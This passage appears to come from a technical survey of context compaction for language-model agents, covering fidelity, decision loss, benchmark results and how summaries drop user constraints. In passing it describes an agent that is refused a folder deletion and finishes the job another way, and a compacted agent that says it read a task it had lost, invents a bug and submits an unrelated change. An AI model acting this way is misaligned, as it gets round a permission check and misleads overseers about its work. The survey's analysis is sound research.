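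Measuring fidelity doesn't require such a forecast. *KVMem* (2026) illustrates this with two different histories that lead to the same summary. Such pairs must exist whenever compression is lossy, and the agent can't tell from the summary alone which history was its own. If a later question depends on the difference, the agent has to guess. Nagy and colleagues similarly conclude that, in human memory, the ability to reconstruct an experience becomes critical when it isn't yet clear which of its features are relevant.

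A summarizer can also be trained for fidelity without any tasks to score. In *SUMONE*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter summarizer on about 5,000 histories from web-search and coding agents. They cut each history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hid half of them at random. A second model predicted the hidden blocks from the summary and the visible ones. A third model scored how much of the hidden content the prediction recovered and how much of the prediction was true. The summarizer's reward was the sum of the two scores, minus a penalty for length. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a stand-in for mutual information, though the second score also penalizes plausible inventions, which mutual information alone would not.

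With these summaries, an agent based on Qwen3.5-35B fixed 59% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. It fixed 63% when working from the full history, but at four times the cost. It fixed 56% when it summarized its own history, and 51% with summaries from the same small model before training. A rival summarizer trained on an agent's behavior reached 57%. Differences of two or three points are within the random variation expected on a benchmark of 500 bugs, so the safest conclusion is that training for fidelity alone did about as well as training for use.

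On LongMemEval-S, which tests memory of long conversations, the new summarizer scored 0.47, compared with 0.77 for the full history. A likely reason for the contrast with coding tasks is that a coding agent can reread the code, but a remark from an old conversation can't be recovered if the summary omits it.

Measuring loss by word count requires no forecast, but it can still favor some information over the rest because it weights every word as equally likely to matter. That is why optimizing for fidelity to the text led to dropping the rule about deletions in the four-facts example.

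The strongest reason to want fidelity is that people can check it. A reviewer with the full history can compare each statement in the summary with it and note what is missing, without rerunning the agent or deciding what it should have done next. Some readers also need the record for its own sake. Suppose an agent tried to delete a folder, was refused permission, and finished the job another way. A summary written only for later decisions could leave out the failed attempt because it has no bearing on the agent's next step, but the person responsible for the system would want to know about it and see the exact command.

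## Loss in later decisions

An agent usually needs its history in order to act well, so another way to judge a summary is by how much worse the agent acts when it has only the summary. Let μ(h, a) be the average reward for taking action a when the true history is h, and let π(z) be the action that the agent chooses after reading the summary z. The decision loss is

decision loss = maxₐ μ(h, a) − μ(h, π(z))

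The first term is the value of the best action given the history, and the second is the value of the action the agent chooses from the summary. The true history appears in both because it determines how an action turns out, whether or not the agent remembers it.

Suppose an agent has to upload a file to one of three servers, A, B or C, and its history shows which one is down. A successful upload earns 1 and a failed one earns 0. If the summary leads the agent to choose B, the decision loss is 0 when A or C is down and 1 when B is down. The summary can leave out the error message, the time of the outage and even which server is down, as long as it names one that works.

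### From states of the world to histories

Planning researchers studied a similar idea, called state abstraction, long before language-model agents existed. For example, a delivery robot that navigates by laser can treat a lit corridor and the same corridor in the dark as one state. Strict forms merge two states only if they lead to the same rewards and the same later states. Looser forms only require that the same action be best in both.

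Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning With Limited Cognitive Load*, add a limit in bits. Their agent earns a reward that depends on its action and its environment, but it can learn only R bits about which environment it is in. The best average reward it can hope for is

max E[U(action, environment)], over all ways of choosing the action with I(environment; action) ≤ R

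They have in mind an agent that is still exploring and has too little time to try every action, so R limits what it can learn, not what it can remember. If we replace the environment with the history, though, the same formula describes a memory. It is then a rate-distortion problem in which the "reconstruction" is an action and the distortion is the reward with its sign reversed. The optimal channel from earlier becomes

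P(a|h) = P̄(a) exp(μ(h, a)/λ) / Z(h)

where λ is the price of information in units of reward, and 1/λ takes the place of β.

In the upload example, if each server is equally likely to be the broken one, remembering which one it is takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, but the agent needs less information just to avoid it. Suppose the agent stores the name of one of the two working servers, chosen at random. Either of the other two could still be the broken one, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the memory provides only 0.58 bits of information about which server is broken. That is enough for every upload to succeed, compared with two in three without memory.

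### When histories can share a memory

*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) applies these ideas to the memory of language-model agents, but it counts memory states instead of bits. When a query arrives, an encoder assigns the history to one of K states, and the agent acts on the state and the query alone. The encoder sees the query before choosing a state, which gives it a large advantage over a compactor that has to write its summary before the query arrives.

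The central theorem is that, for a fixed query, a group of histories can share a state with a decision loss of at most ε exactly when one action comes within ε of the best for every history in the group. The agent takes only one action per state, so that action has to be good enough for all the histories that share the state. Conversely, if such an action exists, the agent can take it whenever it is in that state.

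This nearly restates the definitions, but it clearly distinguishes decision loss from similarity. A session in which server A caught fire and one in which an administrator switched it off can share a state, because servers B and C work in both. Two sessions that differ only in whether the user wrote "always" or "never" may need separate states.

The theorem also leads to bounds on how many states a memory needs. Define the radius of a group C as the smallest worst-case loss from a single action:

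ρ(C) = minₐ max over h in C of [ maxₐ′ μ(h, a′) − μ(h, a) ]

The covering number is the smallest number of groups, each with a radius of at most ε, that together include every history. With that many states, the agent never loses more than ε. The packing number is the size of the largest set of histories in which no two can share a state within ε. If the memory has fewer states than that, two of these histories must end up together, and the agent will lose more than ε on at least one of them. Staying within ε on the whole set therefore takes at least log₂ of the packing number in bits. (The paper states these lower bounds for histories that conflict even at 2ε. Its proofs work equally well at ε, which makes the bounds stronger.)

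For a single known query, a memory never needs more states than there are actions, so two states are enough for any yes-or-no decision, however long the history. Finding the best grouping of histories can still be very hard when there are many actions, even if every reward is known in advance. Each action covers the histories for which it is good enough, so choosing K states means choosing K actions that together cover every history. This is the set-cover problem, which is NP-complete, so an efficient general method would also solve thousands of other problems believed to be hard.

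### Splitting only on proof of conflict

DeMem, the system that the paper proposes, starts with all histories together and separates two of them only when it has evidence that they conflict, rather than searching for the best grouping. For each history and action, it keeps an average of the rewards so far and a margin of error. From these it calculates the least that the agent could be losing if two histories shared a state. If that minimum is above ε, DeMem marks the pair as unable to share. It then treats the marked pairs as the edges of a graph and colors the graph with at most K colors, one for each memory slot, so that the histories in a marked pair never get the same color.

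The researchers prove that DeMem's total loss after T decisions among A actions is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

T × (worst-case loss of its groupings) + √(AKT) + the cost of testing

and that no learner with K states can avoid a loss of order √(AKT) plus T times the loss of the best possible grouping. The cost of testing can be very large. To detect conflicts of size 0.1, the version in the proof has to try every action more than ten thousand times for every history, while a working agent usually sees each history once.

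The three upload histories are a hard case for DeMem's rule. Servers A and B work in the first history, B and C in the second, and A and C in the third. Any two histories can share a state because they have a working server in common, but no server works in all three. The packing number is therefore 1, since no two histories conflict, yet the memory needs two states to avoid all loss. One state could stand for "use B", which is right when A or C is down, and the other for "use A", which is right when B is down.

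DeMem compares histories in pairs, so it finds no conflict and puts all three in one slot, even if other slots are empty. The researchers point out that compatibility between pairs doesn't guarantee compatibility within a group. They calculate a separate upper bound on each group's loss, which would reveal the problem here, but DeMem doesn't split a group when its bound is high. In simulations small enough to find the best grouping by brute force, DeMem's worst-case loss was about 9% above the minimum with three states and equal to the minimum with eight or ten. Cases like the three servers therefore seem to have done little harm in these simulations, though a summarizer that merges notes two at a time could make the same mistake.

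### Average and worst-case loss

These theorems concern the worst-case loss, which is the largest loss over all possible histories. Ordinary rate-distortion theory uses the average loss, which can be much smaller. If server B is down in 1% of sessions, an agent that always uploads to B has an average loss of 0.01 and a worst-case loss of 1.

In the four-facts example, a compactor that minimizes average loss dropped the approval rule once the agent needed it in only 0.2% of sessions. A compactor that minimizes worst-case loss would keep the rule however rarely the agent needs it, because forgetting it could lose 1,000 points, compared with 10 for the failing test and 6 for the library version. The agent would then have to guess the library version, which loses an average of 1.5 points per session.

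The worst-case compactor would make that trade-off even if the rule mattered only once in a billion sessions. Its choices also depend on which histories someone has listed as possible, and for almost any detail, it is easy to imagine a history in which omitting it leads to disaster. Worst-case loss is also harder to measure than average loss. Researchers can estimate an average from a sample of runs, but a thousand runs without an accident provide little evidence about the worst run in a million.

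*MemRefine* (2026) aims for the memory that does best on the least favorable future query. Since nobody can search all possible queries, it has a language model compare related entries in pairs and allow only edits that preserve every fact not stored elsewhere. In practice, the worst-case objective thus becomes essentially a rule of fidelity to the record. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) uses expected reward instead. It leaves the agent unchanged and adjusts the compressor's prompt according to how the agent's later actions turn out over a range of tasks.

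### Tests on long conversations

The main tests of DeMem use LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long, multi-session conversations. The researchers first checked whether similarity predicts what can share a memory. For 1,000 pairs of questions, they used embeddings to measure how similar the relevant parts of the conversations were. They then combined the evidence for both questions, cut it to the memory limit, and had a model try to answer both. Similarity predicted success very weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.103. It ranked a compatible pair above an incompatible one 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

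The experiment is useful evidence against grouping memories by topic, but it doesn't test the theorem directly. The theorem compares histories for a fixed query, while the experiment compares different questions and mostly measures whether their evidence fits into the same space.

The researchers also measured how much of the evidence that human annotators had marked as necessary reached the answering model. With the same memory limit, retrieval by similarity recovered 66% and DeMem recovered 83%. The best possible selection would have recovered 89%. The difference between the two methods was largest for questions about time, where similarity recovered 54% and DeMem 81%, perhaps because passages about the same topic on different dates look alike.

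The final scores are the percentage of answers that two language-model judges accepted. Mnemis, the strongest rival, retrieves memories from a hierarchy of linked notes.

| Memory | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 68.1 | 76.3 |
| Standard retrieval | 63.7 | 69.3 |
| Mnemis | 88.8 | 90.6 |
| DeMem | 91.1 | 92.0 |

DeMem leads Mnemis by 2.3 points with one model and 1.4 with the other. The standard deviation across each system's five runs was about 4 points, so neither lead is convincing. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones probably make better use of a whole conversation.

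The comparison also favors DeMem because it learns from feedback based on correct answers, which an ordinary retrieval system doesn't get. Ten thousand trials per history were impractical, so the researchers replaced the proof of conflict with a simpler test. The model answers two questions from several candidate slots, and language-model judges score the answers against the benchmark's reference answers. If no slot works for both questions, DeMem separates them. With the older Qwen2.5-14B, DeMem scored 49.0%, compared with 46.6% and 45.0% for two rivals that also learn from feedback or from their own memory actions.

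The working system differs from the theory in other ways. At answer time, DeMem still chooses a slot by embedding similarity. Each slot also contains a text summary of part of the conversation, which carries far more information about the history than the choice among ten slots does. In an annotated sample, choosing the wrong slot accounted for more of the estimated loss (0.047) than the limited number of slots (0.035) or missing details in the text (0.024).

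The splitting seems to work fairly well. DeMem separated memories in only 4.6% of the cases where it could have. Of those splits, 85% matched a real conflict in the annotations, but DeMem missed 37% of the real conflicts. On MemoryArena, where agents carry out linked tasks over several sessions, DeMem completed 24% of tasks on average, compared with 20% for a group of retrieval systems and 16% for a long-context model.

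One can also measure the decision value of each passage separately. *Entropic Context Shaping* scores a passage by how much it raises or lowers the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, this method selected relevant conversation turns with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.265, compared with 0.154 for word overlap. The method also requires someone to supply the correct answer.

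### Acting as if with full memory

Policy divergence measures how much an agent's behavior with the summary differs from its behavior with the full history, so researchers can compute it without correct answers. It is zero if the agent would take every action with the same probability in both cases.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability*, worked out the least memory a robot needs to act exactly as a given expert would. In one task, the robot sees which of two sides to grasp an object from and which of two slots to put it in, and then has to wait. It waits the same way whatever it saw, so the current action requires no memory, but it must carry 2 bits because it needs both facts later. After the grasp it needs 1 bit, and after placing the object it needs none. If the correct slot will be displayed again before the robot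 needs it, the robot doesn't have to remember it.

In another task, the object had one of up to 512 hidden masses, which would take 9 bits to identify, but the mass never affected the expert's choices. The trained memory carried only 0.03 bits in total during the grasp. Li and colleagues also found that one history can be compatible with two others that conflict with each other, so merging every compatible pair would put the conflicting histories together.

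Policy divergence and decision loss can rank mistakes in opposite orders. Suppose an agent can run two tests, A and B, in either order with the same result. With its full history it runs A first 90% of the time, and with only the summary, 10% of the time. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between these two policies is 1.76 nats, but the decision loss is zero. Now suppose that forgetting a rule raises the probability of a forbidden deletion from 0.1% to 1%. The divergence is only 0.014 nats, but if the deletion loses 1,000 points, the agent loses 9 more points on average.

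For a single decision, a small divergence limits the change in average reward to at most the range of possible rewards times √(divergence/2). When one possible outcome is a disaster, the range is large, so the guarantee is weak. In the deletion example, it allows a loss of up to 84 points.

The direction of the comparison also matters. *FOCUS* defines its ideal measure so that the penalty is infinite if the summary rules out something the agent might have done with its full history. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) uses the reverse order, which suits prohibitions better because the penalty is infinite if the agent does something it never would have done with its full history.

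Jiang and colleagues used this measure to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that writes its own summaries. After each compaction, the agent continues from the summary, and the same model, given the original context, calculates the probability of each token the agent writes. The training rewards summaries that keep these probabilities close to the agent's own. It also adjusts the agent's later actions toward what the model would have done with the original context. Both supplement the usual reward for completing the task.

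With a window of 32,000 tokens, the agent answered 62.8% of questions on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, compared with 58.2% after training on the task reward alone. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, it scored 51.1%, compared with 46.8%. An agent trained on task reward with four times the window and no compaction scored 63.8% on BrowseComp-Plus and 55.5% on SWE-bench Verified.

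Jiang and colleagues got the full improvement only when they both rewarded the summaries and adjusted the later actions. Rewarding only the summaries lowered the web-research score by 1.5 points and raised the software score by 1.1. Adjusting only the later actions raised the scores by 2.1 and 0.3 points. The agent may therefore have to learn how to use a summary while it learns to write one. The trained agent also performed well under repeated compaction, still scoring 60 to 63% on web research with a window of 16,000 tokens. Colaco and Lahjouji had reported in July 2026 that performance under repeated compaction was almost never measured.

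A more basic problem is that the agent may perform poorly with its full history, and a compactor that perfectly preserved its behavior would also preserve its mistakes. In the LoCoMo results, both GPT models did far worse with the whole conversation than with a good selection from it. *FOCUS* found something similar on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps. GPT-4.1 completed 56.0% of the tasks with its full history and 64.9% with a compressed one.

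*FOCUS* has a model write several plans for the rest of the task and cite the earlier turns that each step depends on, then keeps the turns cited often. This alone scored 56.5%, about the same as the full history. A plan lists what the agent needs to succeed, so it easily omits what the agent has learned not to do. Adding a second check, in which the model looks for uncited turns whose loss could make the agent repeat a mistake, such as a failed login or a rejected request, raised the score to 64.9%.

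### What the reward leaves out

The main objection to decision loss is that it ignores anything the reward leaves out. Suppose that in one history the user required approval before any deletion, and in another the user didn't. If the reward depends only on whether the finished program works, deleting the files at once is the best action in both. By the theorem, the two histories can then share a state with no loss. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* presents its theorem as an exact boundary for "what can be safely forgotten", but forgetting is safe only with respect to the specified reward.

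A natural response is to make the reward account for approval. Suppose the agent now loses 1 point for deleting without approval when the user required it, and 0.01 for asking unnecessarily. Deleting immediately is then no longer acceptable for both histories. If we tolerate a loss of 0.01, asking first is acceptable for both, so the agent can forget the rule as long as it always asks. If we tolerate less, the memory must distinguish the two histories so that the agent still asks when approval is required but doesn't ask otherwise.

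In principle this reply can answer any complaint of the same kind. We can even turn fidelity to the record into a decision problem by letting the actions be reconstructions of the history and subtracting the distortion from the reward. The best action is then a perfect reconstruction, and the decision loss equals the distortion. But because any concern can go into the reward, minimizing decision loss is not a definite objective until someone has specified what the reward contains. Usually nobody has done this for an instruction that a user gives once in the middle of a session.

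Policy divergence avoids part of the problem because it needs no reward. The divergence rises if the agent would have asked for approval with its full history but stops asking after compaction. But it rises very little if deletions are rare, and not at all if the agent would have ignored the rule even with its full history.

Even a complete reward may come too late for a system that learns as DeMem does. DeMem treats histories as equivalent until feedback shows that they conflict, so by default it forgets the differences between them. Agents would have to lose reward for breaking a rule about deletions, often enough to rule out chance, before DeMem learned to remember the rule. Learning from repeated mistakes is acceptable for questions about old conversations, where a wrong answer does little harm, but not for deleting files that nobody can restore.

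## Compacting before the next query is known

DeMem's encoder receives the query before it chooses a memory state, but a compactor usually has to write its summary before the user's next request or the agent's next problem is known. Any measure of the summary's usefulness therefore depends on a forecast of queries. The four-facts example gave this forecast explicitly, as a probability of use for each fact. When a model is prompted only to keep whatever will help with the rest of the work, it has to make the forecast itself.

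Suppose a history contains the answers to eight yes-or-no questions and the summary has room for four of them. If all eight questions are equally likely to come up, the agent has to guess half the time and is wrong 25% of the time. If 95% of the queries concern the four answers that the compactor kept, the error rate is 2.5%. But if the user asks only about the other four, the error rate is 50%, the same as with no memory.

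Some forecasts of what later queries will need merely reflect how a language model usually summarizes. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that summaries by language models tend to give every fact equal weight and to overemphasize whatever the history repeats, whether or not it matters for the task.

An agent could instead store the full history and write a summary to suit each query when it arrives. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, at Claude Fable 5's July 2026 prices, reading a history of 800,000 tokens and writing a summary of 100,000 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes per query. *Cache-Aware Prompt Compression* (2026) points out that a summary that changes with each query also loses the discount for prompt caching, which providers give only when a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. Most agents therefore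 summarize once and reuse the summary.

### A bound on errors

Colaco and Lahjouji aim to minimize the average loss over queries within a budget B, and the forecast affects the objective through that average. In information terms, the aim is to maximize I(Z;Y|Q), the number of bits the summary Z carries about the right answer Y once the query Q is known.

They then derive a lower bound on the probability of a wrong answer, Pₑ, from two standard results. By the data-processing inequality, processing can't add information. The agent computes its answer Ŷ from the summary and the query, so the answer can't carry more information about Y than the summary does:

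I(Y;Ŷ|Q) ≤ I(Y;Z|Q) ≤ B

Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty remains once we have seen the agent's answer. One bit is enough to tell us whether it is right. If it is wrong, log₂ M more bits are enough to identify the right one among M possible answers:

H(Y|Ŷ,Q) ≤ 1 + Pₑ log₂ M

The two left-hand sides add up to H(Y|Q), the uncertainty about the answer for someone who knows only the query. Adding the inequalities and rearranging gives

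Pₑ ≥ (H(Y|Q) − B − 1) / log₂ M

For example, if the answer to the query is a random identifier of eight hexadecimal digits, H(Y|Q) and log₂ M are both 32 bits. An agent with a 15-bit memory must be wrong at least half the time.

The bound is correct but weak. For a yes-or-no question, the right-hand side is never above zero, so the bound rules out nothing. A real summary can hold thousands of bits, more than almost any single answer needs. The derivation also holds for a compactor that sees the query, so the bound can't measure how much worse a compactor does without seeing it.

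Colaco and Lahjouji tested the bound by hiding a key and its value in 2,000 to 8,000 tokens of ordinary text, then shrinking the model's key-value (KV) cache, which stores numbers for each token so that later tokens can refer back to it. All six methods scored at or near zero when less than about a quarter of the cache was left. The methods more likely kept the wrong tokens than ran out of room, because a quarter of the cache still holds the entries for at least 500 tokens, far more than a short value needs. Colaco and Lahjouji, however, write that the bound predicts these scores.

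### What ignorance of the query costs

They also claim that a compactor that doesn't know the query has an effective budget of only about B − H(Q), and call the difference, H(Q), "the precise price of not knowing the query". We can test this with the eight yes-or-no facts, assuming they are independent, both answers to each are equally likely, and the agent will need one of the eight at random. If the compactor knows which fact the agent will need, it can store the answer in 1 bit. If it doesn't, it needs 8 bits to guarantee a right answer. The gap is 7 bits, but H(Q) is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

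Storing eight yes-or-no facts in 4 bits leaves half a bit per fact, and the rate-distortion function gives a lowest possible error rate of 11% for that budget. The claim is therefore wrong, because it implies that 4 bits would be enough for error-free answers. With a thousand facts, the gap is 999 bits, while H(Q) is about 10 bits.

The gap can also be smaller than H(Q). If the eight queries are eight wordings of the same question, one bit answers them all, so not knowing the query adds no bits even though H(Q) is still 3 bits. The gap depends on how much the answers have in common. For error-free answers, a query-blind memory needs the joint entropy of the answers to all possible queries, while a query-aware memory needs only the average entropy of one answer.

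Telling the compactor which question is coming takes H(Q) = 3 bits, far fewer than preparing for every question. If the agent could send its question back to someone who still had the full history, the exchange would take 3 bits for the question and 1 for the answer.

*Task-Aware Answer Preservation under Audio Compression for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) gives a valid lower bound: a query-blind memory needs at least the rate of the hardest single query, whereas a query-aware memory can average over queries. For the eight facts, this bound is only 1 bit, although the query-blind memory needs 8. The bound is more useful when some queries need more bits than others. If one of the eight asks for a 32-bit identifier instead, the query-blind memory must carry at least 32 bits in every session, while the query-aware memory needs an average of 4.9 bits.

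### Experiments with and without the query

Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024) had already compared the two cases in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*. They defined the rate as the share of a prompt's tokens that remain, and the distortion as a language model's error when given the shortened prompt and the query. Finding the best compressor is then a linear program, which they could solve exactly for very short prompts. They used binary strings of 4 to 10 digits and seven questions, such as how many ones a string contains or whether it is a palindrome.

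The best query-aware compressor did much better than the best query-blind one. Of the practical methods tested, only one beat the query-blind optimum, and it both used the question and could vary how many tokens it kept for each prompt. The advantage of using the question depended on what the question asked. Each digit in these strings repeated the previous one 90% of the time, so methods that keep the least predictable tokens keep the places where the digits change. Such methods did well on a question about those changes even without access to it.

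On ten short prompts in ordinary language, the optimal query-aware compressor gave lower error than the full prompt with about 70% fewer tokens, and the optimal query-blind compressor did so with about 40% fewer. Working systems are unlikely to match these savings. The query-aware optimum was calculated by choosing whichever shortened prompt leads the model to the right answer, which requires knowing that answer.

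Later work has mostly looked at the KV cache. Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *The risk of KV cache compression*, prove that once a model's attention can pick out individual tokens, no query-blind method can guarantee substantially lower error in the worst case than keeping a random sample. A method that knows how likely each query is can achieve much lower error, so a good forecast is enough even when the query itself is unknown. The limit on query-blind methods applies to the worst case, and they can still do well on ordinary text.

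An agent can better predict what it will need from memory if it waits before compacting. In *Practical Online KV Cache Compaction for LLM Agents*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) cut each turn in the cache to a fifth of its length, either immediately or one turn later. The delay let them see which parts of the old turn the agent used in the next one. On WideSearch, where agents fill in tables of facts from the web, Qwen3.5-4B scored 44.6 without compaction, 24 to 31 with immediate compaction and 37 to 40 with the delay, depending on the method. Gemma-4-E4B scored 31.9 without compaction, 14 to 17 with immediate compaction and 20 to 27 with the delay. But on BrowseComp-Plus, one of the immediate methods lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score by less than a point.

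A forecast of the next query can guide compaction nearly as well as the query itself when work continues along the same lines. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents*, studied 64 transitions between turns in eight coding sessions. They kept a tenth of the history and measured what share of the next turn's identifiers, such as file and function names, the kept text contained, giving rare ones more weight. Choosing text by the attention it received in the previous turn covered 68%. Also using the new request raised this to 69%, and choosing with full knowledge of the next turn gave 71%. In a test on images, *Query Independent Variable Rate Visual Token Coding* (2026) likewise found that a query-blind coder matched a query-aware one on task accuracy. These results are averages over typical queries, so they reveal little about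 the occasional request that depends on something from much earlier.

### Compaction as a one-way message

Communication complexity, a branch of computer science, already has a theory of this situation. Alice has some data, and Bob has a question about it that Alice doesn't know. Alice can send only one message, and Bob must answer from it. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest budget a compactor needs to reach a given error rate equals the length of the shortest message that lets Bob reach the same rate. In their proof, the compactor corresponds to Alice, and the model that reads the summary corresponds to Bob. The proof does little more than translate one problem into the other, but it lets researchers apply decades of existing results to compaction.

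The eight facts are an example of the index problem from that field. For n independent yes-or-no facts, Alice needs at least n times the rate that the rate-distortion function gives for one fact, so error-free answers take n bits.

Tirmazi and colleagues give a more practical example, in which an agent lists a project's software dependencies and the user later asks whether any of them are on a list of packages with known vulnerabilities. Because the user could ask about any package, the summary has to record the whole set of dependencies. For 500 dependencies out of a million possible packages, that takes about 6,200 bits. If the compactor had known the list in advance, one bit would have been enough.

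The theorem covers a single compaction and assumes that nobody chooses the query after reading the summary. It also concerns only information, so a short message may exist that no language model could write or decode.

### Selecting passages or writing new text

A compactor can select parts of the history or generate new text. According to Tirmazi and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI generate summaries, while Claude Code and OpenCode also select among tool results. A generator can output anything a selector can, so generation never needs a larger budget than selection. Tirmazi and colleagues construct a case in which it needs a smaller one.

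A history contains some subset of n possible items, each of which takes log₂ n bits to write down, and the query asks exactly which items are present. A generator can store n bits, one for each possible item, marking it present or absent. A selector can only keep items that are in the history, so it keeps nothing when the history is empty. When the history has one item, the selector must keep it, because keeping nothing already stands for the empty history. When there are two, it must keep both, because each smaller selection already stands for another history. By the same argument, it must keep all n items when all are present, which takes n log₂ n bits. For 1,024 items, the selector needs 10,240 bits and the generator needs 1,024.

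The logarithmic gap arises even though both compactors know the query, because a selector can't use a short code for "absent". Nobody has worked out which other queries produce such a gap, and it may be small in practice. Nagle and colleagues found that, for their short binary prompts, deleting tokens did almost as well as rewriting the prompt freely.

### A test against a Bloom filter

To see how close a real compactor comes to the minimum, Tirmazi and colleagues chose the task of remembering which items belong to a set, for which good codes are known. The standard tool is a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at zero. Hash functions assign each item several positions in the row, and storing the item sets those bits to one. Looking up an item means checking whether all its bits are one. Stored items always pass, but other items sometimes pass by accident.

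The researchers put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into the context of Claude Opus 4.8 and ran Anthropic's compaction service. In the prompt, they explained that the summary would only be used to decide whether given addresses were in the set, and they allowed any representation. They then queried 200 addresses, half of them from the set, and repeated the experiment three times.

| Memory | Error rate |
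|---|---|
| Full list in context | 2% |
| Bloom filter the size of the summary | about 32% |
| Claude's summary | 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% |
| Guessing | 50% |

Tirmazi and colleagues give a theoretical minimum of about 26% at this size, but their formula assumes a filter that never misses a stored item. Guo and Li's theorem also covers filters that make both kinds of mistake, and it gives a minimum of about 22%.

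The summaries described the set in general terms, mentioning fake PayPal pages, botnet files and a surprising number of sites about Montreal and hockey. These descriptions preserve the topic but can't separate members from non-members, because both came from the same collection. Advance information about the kind of query didn't help the model here.

The comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because it would have had to compute thousands of hashes without a tool. The model also chose to write only about 1,800 characters, so the result doesn't show how well it could use a larger budget. An agent with a command line could save the addresses to a file and search it.

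### When the agent can fetch content back

A memory is reversible if the agent can recover what the compactor dropped, for instance by searching an archive of the history or rereading a file. In terms of Alice and Bob, Bob can now send his question back, which is far cheaper than having Alice prepare for every question. The expected loss from dropping a fact becomes

p × [ s × c + (1 − s) × L ]

where p is the probability that the agent will need the fact, s is the chance that it notices the gap and looks the fact up, c is the cost of doing so, and L is the expected loss if it carries on without the fact.

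This can reverse a compactor's priorities. In the version of the four-facts example where the approval rule was seldom needed, the expected losses from dropping the failing test, the library version and the rule were 4.5, 1.5 and 1.0, so the compactor dropped the rule. Now suppose the agent can look up a missing fact at a loss of half a point. An agent that has to fix a test knows it needs the test's location, and it can check the library version whenever that matters, so the losses for those two facts fall to 0.45 and 0.25. But an agent that has forgotten a rule has no reason to look for it, so the loss for the rule stays at 1.0, which makes the rule the most important fact to keep.

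Yang and colleagues describe two failures of this kind, from a version of their system that ranked text only by its scores. In one, the system dropped a 9,116-character task description and kept the agent's 215-character introduction. The agent said it had read the description, invented a different bug, spent about twenty steps looking for files that didn't exist, and submitted an unrelated change. In the other, the agent forgot its own repair, found the repaired code and concluded that someone else had already fixed the problem. In both cases ordinary tools could have recovered the missing information, but the agent "had no signal that anything needed recovering".

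The finished system always keeps the user's messages and the latest edit to each file. It archives everything else and selects from the archive when a new request arrives. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, the system brought back at least one passage it had left out at 70% of turn changes. On SWE-Together, a test of coding with a simulated user, it scored 28.5, about the same as the 28.7 for a Codex-style summary, but it kept about three times as much text in context. On conversations that gradually revealed a programming task's requirements, it scored 85.4%, compared with 75.4% for the summary. Keeping the full history scored only 65.6%, so part of the advantage probably came from removing distracting text.

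Fetching information again also takes time. In the WideSearch experiment by Liu and colleagues, immediate compaction lengthened Qwen3.5-4B's median run from 24 turns to 28, 50 or 82, depending on the method, perhaps because the agent had to repeat searches. Agents may also look things up unnecessarily. *Same Context, Different Agents* found that in one group of models, 81% of repeated calls rechecked a value that was still in memory. GPT-5.5 made 100 or more calls in 42% of its runs with compaction, at eight times the usual cost, and never did so without compaction.

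### Repeated compaction

Reversibility should matter more when an agent compacts many times, because the losses add up. If every compaction preserved 97% of the facts and the losses were independent, 86% would remain after five compactions and 43% after 28.

Colaco and Lahjouji ran a small experiment on this in July 2026 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The model read a long document in chunks, with twelve key-value facts spread through it. It either periodically replaced its memory with a summary or kept all the chunks in an archive and retrieved the relevant one for each question. Recall with the archive stayed near 0.95 regardless of how often compaction took place. With summaries, recall was between 0.33 and 0.56, and it was lowest when compaction was most frequent.

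Colaco and Lahjouji conclude that reversible compaction is better at an equal budget, but the budget doesn't count the archive, which contains the whole document. The experiment therefore compares a summary with a search of the full text. That may be the right comparison for a developer, since disk space is cheap, but it doesn't show that one compression method is better than another. The summaries lost many facts at every frequency, but that doesn't establish the faster-than-linear growth in errors that the researchers had predicted. The model was also very weak by 2026 standards, and the newer models in *Same Context, Different Agents* mostly lost far less at each rewrite.

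The questions also made retrieval easy, because each was about a particular fact that the system could search for. An agent asked to free up disk space has no such cue to search for an old message that reads "Check with me before you remove anything".

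## Preserving goals and constraints

If a user asks an agent to free disk space and adds "Check with me before you remove anything", the added instruction limits how the agent may do the task. Removing it changes which actions are acceptable but not the goal, so a summary can omit it and still describe the task correctly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, call such an instruction a side constraint, which they define as a user's requirement or preference that governs how a system carries out its task and continues to apply in later turns. It applies until the user revises or revokes it, or until its scope ends.

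In one example, a user asks an assistant to email Sarah about running late and, from now on, to show a draft before sending anything. Telling Sarah is the goal, and one email achieves it. The request for drafts is a side constraint, which still applies to an email to somebody else next week. Other side constraints limit what information the assistant may reveal, require a process (search the web before every answer), settle a choice between equally good options (use metric units) or fix the form of the output (reply only in bullet points).

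A history also contains the reasons behind past choices. *Facts as First Class Objects* includes a simulated software project in which the team sets a retry limit of 7 instead of the usual 3, because it had tested the number after a failure. An agent working from a summary that gives only the project's goal and next steps would probably set the limit to 3. If the summary includes the 7 but not the reason, the agent can't tell whether someone chose the number carefully, and may change it the first time it causes a problem.

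An agent that has lost its goal can't get far. One that has lost a side constraint keeps working, and may even finish sooner.

### The inbox that triggered compaction

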